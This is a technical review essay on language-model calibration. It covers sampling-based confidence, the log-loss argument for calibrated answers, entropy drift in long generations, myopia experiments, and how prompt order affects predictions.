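An answer can be worded in too many ways to list, so the method uses sampling. The prompt contains five solved questions followed by the new one. The solved questions set the style of the answer: a word or short phrase, one complete sentence, or step-by-step reasoning that ends in an answer (chain of thought). For the sentence style, the examples vary in structure so that the model will vary its wording.

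The model then answers the same question 50 times at temperature 1, which samples tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. A lower temperature would favour the most likely tokens and make the samples agree more often than those probabilities imply.

Each response is then reduced to its core answer. For short and reasoned answers to mathematics problems, a program extracts the final answer and standardises the notation. For the rest, a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extracts the answer and is instructed not to correct mistakes. On trivia questions, it also judges whether two answers agree, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are grouped together.

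The model's confidence is the largest group's share of the samples, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer is right. With 35 samples for Paris, 10 for Rome and 5 for Berlin, the model predicts Paris with 70% confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues repeat this for up to 10,000 questions from each set. They then compare confidence with accuracy using a smoothed version of expected calibration error, which averages over neighbouring confidences instead of using fixed bins.

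Fifty samples give a rough estimate of the model's confidence, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points when the true value is 70%. The estimate also tends to be too high, because the largest group is partly the largest by luck. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 50 possible dates, each has a 2% chance, but the most common date in 50 samples will usually come up three or four times. The measured confidence is then 6% or 8%, and the model looks slightly overconfident. Grouping different answers together by mistake also raises the measured confidence, and splitting one answer across groups lowers it.

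One advantage of sampling is that it doesn't require asking the model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models assign higher confidence to an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged 16 percentage points on P(True).

### Why log loss should calibrate whole answers

The log losses on an answer's tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole answer. Training therefore penalises a model for giving a low probability to the full answer that appears in the text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model is miscalibrated about meanings, a simple correction would reduce this penalty.

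Take all the questions on which a model has 70% confidence, and suppose its top answer is right on only 60% of them. The correction is to multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.64 on these questions, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Confidence falls to 60%, and the different wordings of "Paris" keep the same probabilities relative to one another. So do all the other answers. The only part of the loss that changes is the part that depends on whether the correct answer is in the top group. Before the correction, this part averages

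−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696,

and afterwards it averages

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673.

The correction reduces log loss by about 0.023 nats per question, where a nat is the unit of log loss computed with the natural logarithm. A model that had already made every reduction of this kind could not be overconfident in this way.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if its average loss can't be lowered by any reweighting that raises or lowers the top answer's probability by an amount depending only on the model's confidence in that answer. The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers, whether by meaning or by first letter.

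They also prove a version for models that are only nearly calibrated. The possible reduction in loss is roughly proportional to the square of the calibration error, so correcting a gap of ten percentage points between confidence and accuracy could lower the loss by about 0.02 nats, and correcting a gap of two points could lower it by about 0.001. Training on log loss therefore does little to remove small errors, and we should expect some to remain.

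### Predicting the answer before writing it

The correction is simple when it applies to complete answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To make Paris less likely overall, it has to adjust the probability of its first token, when several possible first tokens could still lead to Paris. The adjusted probability of each token is proportional to

old probability × [1 + (c − 1)g],

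where c is the factor for the top answer (0.64 in the example) and g is the chance that an answer continuing from that token will end up in the top group. Suppose the model has three possible first tokens:

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending at Paris (g) | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.400 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| It | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.524 |
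| Rome | 0.100 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.133 |

The total chance of answering Paris falls from 70% to 60%, as intended, although "It" becomes slightly more likely. To learn to do this, a network would have to be able to compute its overall confidence in the top answer before it writes anything, because that confidence determines c. It would also have to be able to compute g for each token it might write next. Both are facts about the model's own future output, so it doesn't have to know which answer is right.

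It is easy to imagine a model estimating the spread of its own answers from the question alone when asked for the capital of France. When a problem takes ten lines of algebra, though, the model often can't predict which answer it will reach until it has written those lines. The theory therefore predicts calibration where a model can make this estimate, and gives no reason to expect calibration elsewhere.

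Only part of this argument is proved:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If no reweighting of the top answer would lower the loss, the top answers are calibrated | Proved, along with the converse |
| Pretraining leaves no saving that the model could easily have learned to make | Assumed, with a theorem about a simplified case |
| If a model can predict its own answers, it can easily learn the reweighting | Proved only that a small addition to the network could compute it |

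The argument depends mostly on the assumption about pretraining, which Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proposed in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023). A later theorem supports it for training that finds the lowest loss available to a network of a given size. In that case, any correction that smaller networks can represent would reduce the loss only a little. Real training doesn't reach that minimum, but the assumption is much weaker than requiring a perfect predictor, since a model's loss can be far above the best possible even when there is no easy way to reduce it.

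Training practice is also some evidence for it. Language model developers watch the loss on text held out from training and stop training before it starts to rise, whereas image classifier developers care more about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why some image classifiers are severely overconfident while all the base language models they tested were well calibrated when answering directly.

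### Short answers and single sentences

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on 28 base models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and many post-trained models. The models have between 0.5 and about 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets test mathematics: GSM8K contains school problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mainly synthetic problems at competition level. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and SimpleQA's makers selected theirs to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

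Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. No other combination of model type and answer style was reliably calibrated. The figures for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the differences can be:

| Model and style of answer | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, one sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
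| Base, step-by-step reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, one sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, step-by-step reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The calibration errors near 0.95 mean that the models were almost totally confident in answers that were almost all wrong. The answer format may be part of the cause. Qwen models sometimes reasoned even when the prompt called for a single word, and the testers discarded short-style answers longer than 15 characters on mathematics problems.

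The results for full sentences are the best evidence that the model is calibrated over the meanings of its answers. A model answering in sentences spreads its probability over many strings, but the total for all strings that give the same answer is about as well calibrated as when the model answers in a single word. One would expect this from a predictor that first determines how likely each answer is and then chooses a wording, although the test doesn't show that the network works in that order.

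Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the large ones, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error across models. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger models were better calibrated on lettered options. The theory doesn't predict an effect of size, since a small model can estimate well how its own answers will be spread even if most of them are wrong. On SimpleQA, for example, a weak model can be calibrated by scattering its samples over many names.

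It is harder to say how much of this comes from ordinary pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues describe their base models as "pretrained-only", but midtraining may have included questions and answers, and three of the models are Qwen2.5 versions specialised in mathematics. Such data would fit the theory better than the predictive-model story, since the theory requires only log loss and familiar questions.

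### What post-training does to agreement between samples

The theory relies on log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues compare Mistral 7B, a Zephyr model made from it by supervised fine-tuning, and the same Zephyr model after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated. The base and fine-tuned models, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated.

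*Know When You're Wrong* reports a similar contrast in an experiment with tighter controls. It trains three versions of the post-trained Qwen3 4B on the same data. The average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 with supervised fine-tuning, but only to 0.135 with reinforcement learning and 0.117 with DPO. Confidence was measured as the probability of a class label, or of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. The result therefore supports the argument about log loss but doesn't test agreement between samples. The training data also came from the same seven tasks as the test and included the yes-or-no questions.

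That may explain why supervised fine-tuning helped here but hurt OLMo 2 on TriviaQA in Tan and colleagues' tests, since general instruction data contains little that resembles a trivia quiz. In the 2025 version of their abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed instruction tuning by reinforcement learning for breaking calibration. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they write more broadly that "instruction-tuning procedures" do this, which fits the OLMo 2 result better.

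Tan and colleagues also tested a related measure, semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and scores how widely they are spread across the groups. For three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the resulting confidence was off by 0.19 to 0.36 on TriviaQA and by 0.42 to 0.52 on Natural Questions. Some of this error may come from converting entropy into confidence, but the results are consistent with post-training making models repeat one answer whether or not it is right.

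### Reasoning in steps makes base models underconfident

On mathematics problems, the base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step. For the Qwen3 8B base model on OpenMathInstruct-2, the calibration error rose from 0.017 with a short answer to 0.203 with reasoning. The problems were the same, so mathematics alone can't be the cause. The models were also underconfident, which is unexpected.

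This happens because wrong answers tend to be spread over many different values. Suppose a model attempts a GSM8K problem 50 times, and 30 of the solutions reach the correct answer of 72. The other 20 contain errors and end at a dozen different numbers. The confidence is only 60%, but 72 is by far the most common answer. If most problems follow this pattern, the most common answer is nearly always right, so answers with 60% confidence have an accuracy close to 100%.

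If the top answers of a base model in this position are right 98% of the time, raising their probability from 60% to 98% would reduce its loss by 0.42 nats per question, almost twenty times the reduction in the earlier example. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, the model can't make this correction because it lacks the information it needs when it starts to write. To favour solutions that end at 72, it would have to predict from the start that most of its solutions will end there. Reasoning helps the model find answers it couldn't produce immediately, and for those answers the theory gives no reason to expect calibration.

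This is a problem for the plan of sampling research from a predictor, because research involves long chains of reasoning. If the predictor gives the most likely conclusion too little probability, it gives the others too much in total, so a sampled document is more likely to contain a mistake than the human work it is supposed to predict. When the answer is a number, a user can take many samples and keep the most common result, but a program can rarely match and count the conclusions of research papers.

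Underconfidence is a milder fault than the overconfidence of assistants, because it preserves the ranking of the answers. Reasoning also seems to help some post-trained models. For the post-trained Qwen3 8B, the error in the table was 0.947 for short answers, 0.507 for sentences and 0.126 with reasoning. The error with reasoning was lower than the base model's 0.203. This may be because post-training narrows the distribution of immediate answers until nearly every sample is the same, while separate chains of reasoning bring back some variety. The effect isn't consistent, since post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

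### Training a model to predict its own answers

According to the theory, calibration depends on whether a model can predict the spread of its answers from the question. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 responses from the model and kept only the final answers. They then trained the same model to produce these answers directly from the question.

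The training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small number of new ones. This restriction matters because the theory is about what a model could learn easily. If the original model reaches 72 in 60% of its samples after reasoning, the adapted model should answer 72 with 60% probability without writing any steps. It has to reproduce the original model's mistakes too, so the training needs no answer key.

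They measured success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's distribution of final answers and the adapted model's predictions. Testing five models in three styles gave 15 results. Where the divergence was small, the original model was well calibrated. Both the divergence and the calibration error were high for answers reached by reasoning and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers in sentences.

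This fits the theory, but 15 results from one family of models on one set of questions are limited evidence. The short-answer results test very little, because a model that answers in a single word already produces its distribution of final answers directly, so the adapter has almost nothing to learn. Most of the correlation comes from the difference between reasoned answers and the other two styles, and the experiments had already shown that reasoned answers differ from the others in calibration. The small model's sentence answers are more informative, because self-prediction and calibration failed together in a style that larger models handled well. A stronger test would keep the style fixed and use questions that vary in how predictable a model's answer is.

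If the connection holds up, researchers could use the self-prediction test to estimate whether a base model's confidence can be trusted on questions that nobody has answered yet. The questions would still have to resemble the training text, since a model may predict its own answers perfectly on a subject where its training text was misleading.

### Agreement between long answers

The most direct follow-up seems to contradict the finding about reasoning. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) sampled ten long answers to each prompt in seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. They used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence. Of the four measures they tried, only this one was well calibrated.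 P(True) and stated percentages had almost no connection with accuracy in most models.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Müller and colleagues used only instruction-tuned and reasoning models for this experiment, because base models did not understand the tasks well enough to write long answers. Their positive result is therefore evidence against the view that post-training always breaks calibration by meaning, but it isn't evidence about the underconfidence of base models.

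The measurements differ too. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models reason about each option separately and decide whether it was correct. The samples therefore fall into two groups, and the larger group always has at least half of them. When an answer can be any number, the most common one can have a much smaller share, so there is more room for underconfidence. Müller and colleagues also summarise calibration with the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model that was always exactly 20 points underconfident would have a correlation of 1. But they describe the calibration plots as well aligned too, so the choice of statistic probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

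In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the option letter after it had finished reasoning. For gpt-oss and Magistral, that probability was close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities stayed spread out and were calibrated about as well as those of base models or better. Models from the same provider behaved alike, which suggests that details of training matter more than reasoning itself. The developers haven't published enough about their training for outsiders to check this.

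They also list conditions under which agreement is misleading. A question may have more than one valid reading, or the samples may be grouped incorrectly. The most serious condition for a text predictor is a systematic error that appears in nearly every sample, because the model is then highly confident in a falsehood. A consistent false rule of the kind Krestnikov studied could produce such an error.

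*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports worse calibration on mathematics. All the base models it evaluated had calibration errors above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers increased those errors. Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence instead. But papers on reinforcement learning often use "base model" to mean whatever model the training starts from, which may already be instruction-tuned. The two results conflict only if the models had no training beyond pretraining and the studies measured confidence in comparable ways.

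None of this work repeats the original test on base models. Tan and colleagues come closest, but they used average token probabilities. The evidence that base models are calibrated by meaning still comes mainly from Nakkiran and colleagues, whose experiments are extensive and used public models that other groups could test again.

### Familiar questions and rare answers

Strictly, the theory applies only when the test questions come from the distribution the model trained on. Base models aren't trained only on trivia or school mathematics, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining text is varied enough for them to behave as if they were. They also sketch a proof that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can easily recognise which kind each question is. The predictive-model story similarly expects a base model to recognise the source of the text in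 any prompt.

They expect exceptions on some question sets, such as TruthfulQA, where the correct answers differ from what people usually write. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA with lettered options. If the exam-like format was the reason, five correctly solved examples might have the same effect on written answers. The theory is hard to refute on this point because a failure can always be attributed to unfamiliar questions, unless someone specifies beforehand which questions count as familiar.

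The most important restriction for the predictive-model story is that the questions must be familiar. The story's prompts describe imagined worlds for which no held-out text exists, so developers can't check whether the model's loss on such text is low, and the argument about easy reductions in loss doesn't apply. Calibration might still carry over from familiar subjects if the model gets its probabilities from a general understanding of how people work, but the evidence from quizzes and mathematics problems can't settle whether it does.

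The measure also covers only the most common answer. Suppose that on some class of questions, answer A is right 60% of the time, and B and C are each right 20% of the time. One model gives them 60%, 20% and 20%, and another gives them 60%, 39% and 1%. Both get a perfect score, although the second underestimates C by a factor of twenty. The plan to sample research depends on small probabilities like this one.

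Nakkiran and colleagues think it would be too much to expect base models to be calibrated over all possible answers. A correction to the whole distribution could depend on every probability in it, so there are far too many possible corrections for a model to learn from examples. They think their theory may extend to a somewhat stronger kind of calibration than the one they tested. A partial check would take little work, because the existing samples contain the necessary data. A researcher could collect every answer that came up in exactly five of the 50 samples and count how many were right. For a calibrated model, about one in ten should be.

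## Measuring calibration over long generated passages

The plan to sample research from a predictor requires generating documents thousands of tokens long, but the model doesn't generate text during pretraining. It predicts each token of a human document from the human text before it, so a bad prediction at one position doesn't change the context for the next. During generation, each sampled token becomes part of the context. A slightly odd word makes the passage a little less like the training data, which worsens the model's next predictions and makes further odd words more likely. A model could therefore be well calibrated on short answers and still drift away from the document it is meant to predict. Base models are underconfident when they reason in steps, which suggests that results on short answers don't carry over to longer text.

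### Comparing entropy with log loss

Entropy calibration compares two averages over a set of prompts. For a prompt x, let y be the human continuation and ŷ a continuation sampled from the model p̂. The model is entropy calibrated if

E[−ln p̂(ŷ | x)] = E[−ln p̂(y | x)].

The left side is the model's entropy, its average uncertainty while it generates. The right side is its log loss on human text. Dividing both by the number of tokens gives per-token figures. A perfect predictor passes because its samples have the same distribution as human text.

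Here is an example with invented numbers, in nats per token:

| Position in the passage | Log loss on human text | Entropy while generating |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–300 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Tokens 301–600 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Tokens 601–900 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The averages are 2.5 and 3.0, so the calibration error is 0.5 nats per token. Taking the exponential of a figure in nats gives roughly the effective number of choices for the next token. In the last stretch, that number is 11 for human text and 30 for the model's own text.

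Passing this test proves little. A model that ignored the context and drew every word independently at its overall frequency would pass exactly, yet produce incoherent text. Like the forecaster whose average prediction matches the overall share of rainy days, it gets only an average right. Failing is more informative, because it means the model's own text differs from human text.

### The first measurements

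Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for four models in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* and found that entropy was higher than log loss in all of them. The gap was largest for GPT-2, whose effective number of choices was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own text, a difference of about 0.95 nats per token. The entropy rose quickly as the generated passage got longer.

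They also worked out how large the gap could be. Let ε be the amount by which a model's average log loss exceeds the lowest possible, T the number of tokens in the passage, and M the size of the vocabulary. Over the whole passage the excess loss adds up to Tε. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can differ between human and generated text, and the limit grows with the square root of that total. For a slightly smoothed version of the model, the gap per token is at most

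√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T).

With ε = 0.01, T = 1,000 and M = 50,000, the bound is 48 nats. Entropy per token can't exceed ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so any possible gap satisfies the bound. Guaranteeing a gap below 1 nat would require an ε of about 0.000004. Braverman and colleagues show that this worst-case bound can't be improved, so a low log loss on human text doesn't by itself keep the entropy of generated text from drifting.

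They also proved that a correction exists. It raises the probability of every possible passage to the same power, choosing the power that gives the lowest log loss on human text, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The corrected model is entropy calibrated and predicts human text at least as well as the original. Nobody can compute the correction exactly, because the rescaling requires summing over all possible passages. The theorem guarantees a minimum reduction in log loss, but for a gap like GPT-2's this is only about 0.004 nats per token. Removing even a large drift may therefore reduce the training loss very little, as is also the case for small calibration errors on short answers.

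### Larger models drift almost as much

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether the problem goes away with scale. The study used 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 examples from each of three sources: Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. The prompt contained 128 tokens of the human text, plus the premise for stories or the problem for programming solutions. The model then wrote up to 1,024 tokens.

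Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, while the entropy of the generated text rose. On articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but on code it rose less in the larger models.

Cao and colleagues summarise the effect of size with a scaling exponent. An exponent of −0.05, their overall figure for articles and stories, means that the calibration error is proportional to the model's size to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times larger has an error only about 21% smaller. For code the exponent is about −0.3, and the same increase in size removes about 75% of the error. The results differ between older and newer families:

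| Text | Word-frequency exponent (α) | Predicted scaling exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The averages cover a wide range of outputs. Cao and colleagues print excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B, including an encyclopedia entry on an episode of *The Office* with an entropy of 0.07 nats per token and a numbered list of tropical storms at 0.55. They describe such low-entropy passages as repetitive or copied from the training text. Passages near 2.5 read well, and one at 7.6 is a jumble of broken code and symbols. Some of the model's passages are therefore much too predictable even though its average entropy is too high.

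### Rare words and derailment

The predicted exponents in the table come from a deliberately simple text generator. It counts the words in a training text of m words and writes by drawing words at those frequencies. If it ever draws a word that occurred only once in training, it derails, and every later word comes from a more uncertain distribution. If the chance of derailing is q at each step and derailment adds C nats of entropy, the expected entropy at step t is about

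H₀ + qtC,

where H₀ is the entropy at the start and qt is small. With invented values of q = 0.001 and C = 3, entropy is about 0.3 nats higher after 100 words.

More training text lowers q, but the rate depends on how many rare words the text contains. If the i-th most common word has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, then q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). Ten times as much text reduces q by 54% at α = 1.5 but by only 19% at α = 1.1, because at the lower α a larger text also adds many new words that occur just once.

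The predictions are fairly close to the measurements, but this is weaker support than it looks because there are only three kinds of text, and articles and stories behaved almost identically. The formula requires α to be above 1, so the positive exponent for Wikipedia can't be read as more than "no improvement". Real language models also don't draw words independently, so the explanation works only if ideas and phrasings have a long tail of rare cases, as words do. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because of midtraining on cleaner and less varied text, but they couldn't check this because only Pythia, of the four families, has public training details.

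Some of the drift might come from good prediction. A document that already contains a garbled sentence is probably a bad scan or a spam page, so more garbled text is likely to follow. The model would then be predicting correctly from a context that no longer resembles the document the user wanted. This is a less serious problem for the training story than failing to predict at all, but the user still doesn't get the research.

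### How truncated sampling hides the drift

Users rarely see this drift because they rarely sample from a model's full distribution. Common alternatives are to lower the temperature, to keep only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling), or to keep the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p sampling). All three suppress the improbable tokens that might start the drift.

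They also suppress rare tokens that people use. If a model's probabilities are accurate and top-p sampling with p = 0.9 discards a full 10% of the probability at every step, only about one in 38,000 human passages of 100 tokens would contain no discarded tokens. Cao and colleagues measure this loss of diversity by the log loss on human text, which stays low only if the model gives reasonable probability to everything people write. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to values between 0.95 and 0.8, entropy fell and log loss rose. Entropy and log loss matched at similar temperatures for small and large models, as expected if the models drift at similar rates.

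Instruction tuning had much the same effect. It reduced entropy and raised log loss, and it left the entropy of the largest models too low. The pattern varied between model families. In Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, although Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokeniser's settings. The lower entropy helps to explain how assistants can write long, coherent answers when their base models drift.

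Truncation makes sampled research more readable, but the samples no longer follow the distribution that the model learned. If the model gives a 5% chance to a document by an AI author, or to an unusual idea that happens to be right, truncation may make that outcome much rarer than 5%. Fluent output is therefore poor evidence that outcomes appear in the correct proportions.

### A correction that looks ahead

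Cao and colleagues prove that calibration needn't cost diversity, provided that someone can train models to predict future entropy. Their procedure replaces the probability p of each candidate token with one proportional to

p^(1+α) × exp(−αF),

where F is the expected entropy of the rest of the passage if the model chooses that token. Here α is the strength of the correction, chosen at each position to minimise log loss on human text.

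Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary word has a probability of 90% and leaves 20 nats of entropy in the rest of the passage, while a strange word has a probability of 10% and leaves 26 nats. With α = 0.1, the correction lowers the strange word's probability to 4.7%. If the strange word also left 20 nats, its probability would fall only to 8.2%. The correction therefore most reduces the probability of rare words that leave high entropy, whereas lowering the temperature reduces the probability of equally rare words by the same amount, whatever entropy they leave.

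If the predictions of future entropy are off by δ on average, the remaining calibration error is at most 2δ per token plus a small term for imperfect optimisation, and log loss is no higher than before. This result shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. However, the exact procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible token, which is 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000.

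The corrected model would also favour tokens that make the rest of the passage easier to predict, but only because the original model gives tokens that derail the passage more probability than human writers do. The correction stops before it would raise log loss. This preference can look like a violation of the myopia assumption, but it is evidence of steering only if it is stronger than the one found in human text.

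### Rising entropy and repetition loops

A base model that steered towards predictable text should produce text with lower entropy than its log loss on human writing. The models that Cao and colleagues tested produced text with higher entropy than their log loss, and the gap widened as the text got longer. This is indirect evidence against strong steering. But accumulated errors could raise entropy more than a weak preference for predictable text lowers it, so the average entropy would not reveal that preference.

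*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) seems to disagree, since it reports that entropy typically declines during generation. The difference may be due to its focus on mainly post-trained models, its tasks, or its sampling method. A decline also wouldn't establish steering, because human text becomes easier to predict too. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner (2025) found that for many kinds of English text, uncertainty about what comes next keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. A fair test must therefore compare generated and human text at the same distance from the start.

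Greedy decoding can cause repetition loops even when every individual prediction is accurate and the model has no preference for predictable text, although these loops look more like steering. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token, and under it a base model can write the same sentence again and again until its text is almost perfectly predictable. Suppose that when a sentence has appeared twice in a row, real documents repeat it a third time in 60% of cases, and that the figure stays at 60% after each further repeat. A model that predicts these rates accurately will soon leave the loop if it samples from its predictions, but it will never leave if it always takes the most likely option.

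An experiment with GPT-2 shows how much the decoding rule matters. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, had the model continue human text for 32 tokens and then put back the original human continuation. The average log loss on the generated tokens was 3.5 with full sampling and 1.2 with greedy decoding. The weights were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the tokens were chosen. The generated text also increased the loss on the first human token after it, by 8.7 with full sampling and 9.6 with greedy decoding, while random tokens increased it by only 6.4. This second result is harder to interpret, because fluent text that stops mid-sentence can give one particular next word a high probability, and the original document may not continue with that word.

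### Experiments on myopia

Pretraining doesn't reward steering, because the training text is fixed in advance. Caspar Oesterheld illustrates this in a comment on janus's 2023 AI Alignment Forum essay, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, with a toy example in which a model predicts two symbols in turn. When the first is 0, the second is always 0, and when the first is 1, the second is hard to predict. A steering model would predict 0 too often for the first symbol. But training supplies the real first symbol whatever the model predicted. If 0 and 1 are equally common, putting 70% on 0 raises the loss on the first symbol from 0.69 to 0.78 and doesn't lower the loss on the second.

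The argument is weaker when the training text includes writing by language models, since the text may then depend on how such models behave. Midtraining mixes often contain such text. A base model trained on it might also learn an unusually predictable style just by imitating it, which could look like steering in a behavioural test.

Several experiments have tested a different kind of myopia, in the network's internal computation. While predicting one token, a transformer can also compute things that will only be useful later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured this by training some networks normally and others with a change that prevented training from shaping the computation at each position to be useful at later ones. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the log loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the restriction. They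 also trained a network that received the normal model's computations from earlier positions but only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raises the normal model's loss at the current position by about 0.02 nats. Preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tried, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found a much bigger gap in tiny models trained on simple stories, with a loss of 3.29 under the restriction and 2.53 without it, but nearly all the internal features it examined mainly served the next prediction directly. These studies show that base models can compute information for later tokens, which makes the current prediction slightly worse. They don't show that the models favor words that make later words easier to predict. A model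 can compute part of a later step in a problem early and still give accurate probabilities for the next word.

In late 2022, Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment prompted models to choose at random between two lettered options, one toxic and one friendly, and compared the probabilities of the two letters over 1,088 prompts. The base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference on average, while three of the four InstructGPT models, which had been through post-training, clearly favoured the friendly option. Murphy and Kinniment later realised that a myopic model could also favour the friendly option if it had learned to avoid a letter next to toxic text. The result for the base models is not very informative either, because there is no particular reason why friendly text should be easier to predict.

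Murphy and Kinniment suggested a better test for base models, using a rare token that is followed by very predictable text, such as a long string of the letter "a". A myopic model should give that token the probability it has in the training text, while a model that steers toward predictable text should give it more. They expected GPT-3 to pass but didn't run the test, and nobody seems to have published results from it since. It would be fairly easy to run on models with public training text, such as Pythia and Olmo 3. Researchers could count how often certain phrases lead into boilerplate, such as a software licence, and compare those frequencies with the model's probabilities. They would also need control phrases that are just as rare but lead into ordinary prose, because a model may simply overestimate all rare continuations.

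## Testing whether a prompt works as evidence

If a prompt works as an observation, as Hubinger and colleagues suppose, then changing it should change the model's predictions by as much as the change in evidence warrants. Most researchers have instead changed prompts in ways that preserve their meaning and counted any change in the answers as a fault. But wording is evidence too. A question typed in lower case with no question mark is more likely to come from a forum than from an exam paper, and the answer below it is more likely to be wrong. A good predictor should therefore give the correct answer less probability when someone removes the capitals, even though the meaning is the same. A fair test needs to compare prompts that carry the same evidence about their source.

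### Prompts that carry the same evidence

The cleanest method is to reorder items whose order carries no information. If a tester draws worked examples at random, every order is equally likely, so the order gives no evidence about the next answer. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. Testers can also move the options of a multiple-choice question to different letters, since exam writers rarely have a reason to put the right answer under a particular letter. Changing spacing, punctuation or capitals is a weaker test because their use varies with the kind of document.

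A model that ignored order would pass a reordering test, so the test needs a control in which order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes one for models fine-tuned to imitate participants in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the earlier trials were exchangeable. In the other, people chose between payments at different times, and each offer depended on the previous choice, so order mattered. Shuffling the earlier trials 50 times barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in the odd-one-out experiment but did change them in the payment experiment.

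When a format might carry evidence, two checks can distinguish a justified change in predictions from noise. First, models that learned from the same text should have learned the same associations between format and source, so their predictions should move in the same direction. Second, the change should lower log loss on real documents in that format. Most studies report only accuracy, but many cover several models, so the first check is often possible.

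### Order, empty inputs, spacing and letters

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labelled film reviews in up to 24 orders, followed by a new review to label. With the same four reviews, some orders gave an accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, which is chance. With the bad orders, a model usually gave nearly every review the same label. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders was 0.6 percentage points on film reviews but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

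Good orders did not carry over between models. With one order, the largest GPT-2 model was 88.7% accurate and the next largest was 51.6% accurate. Across the 24 orders, the correlation between the scores of the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models was 0.05.

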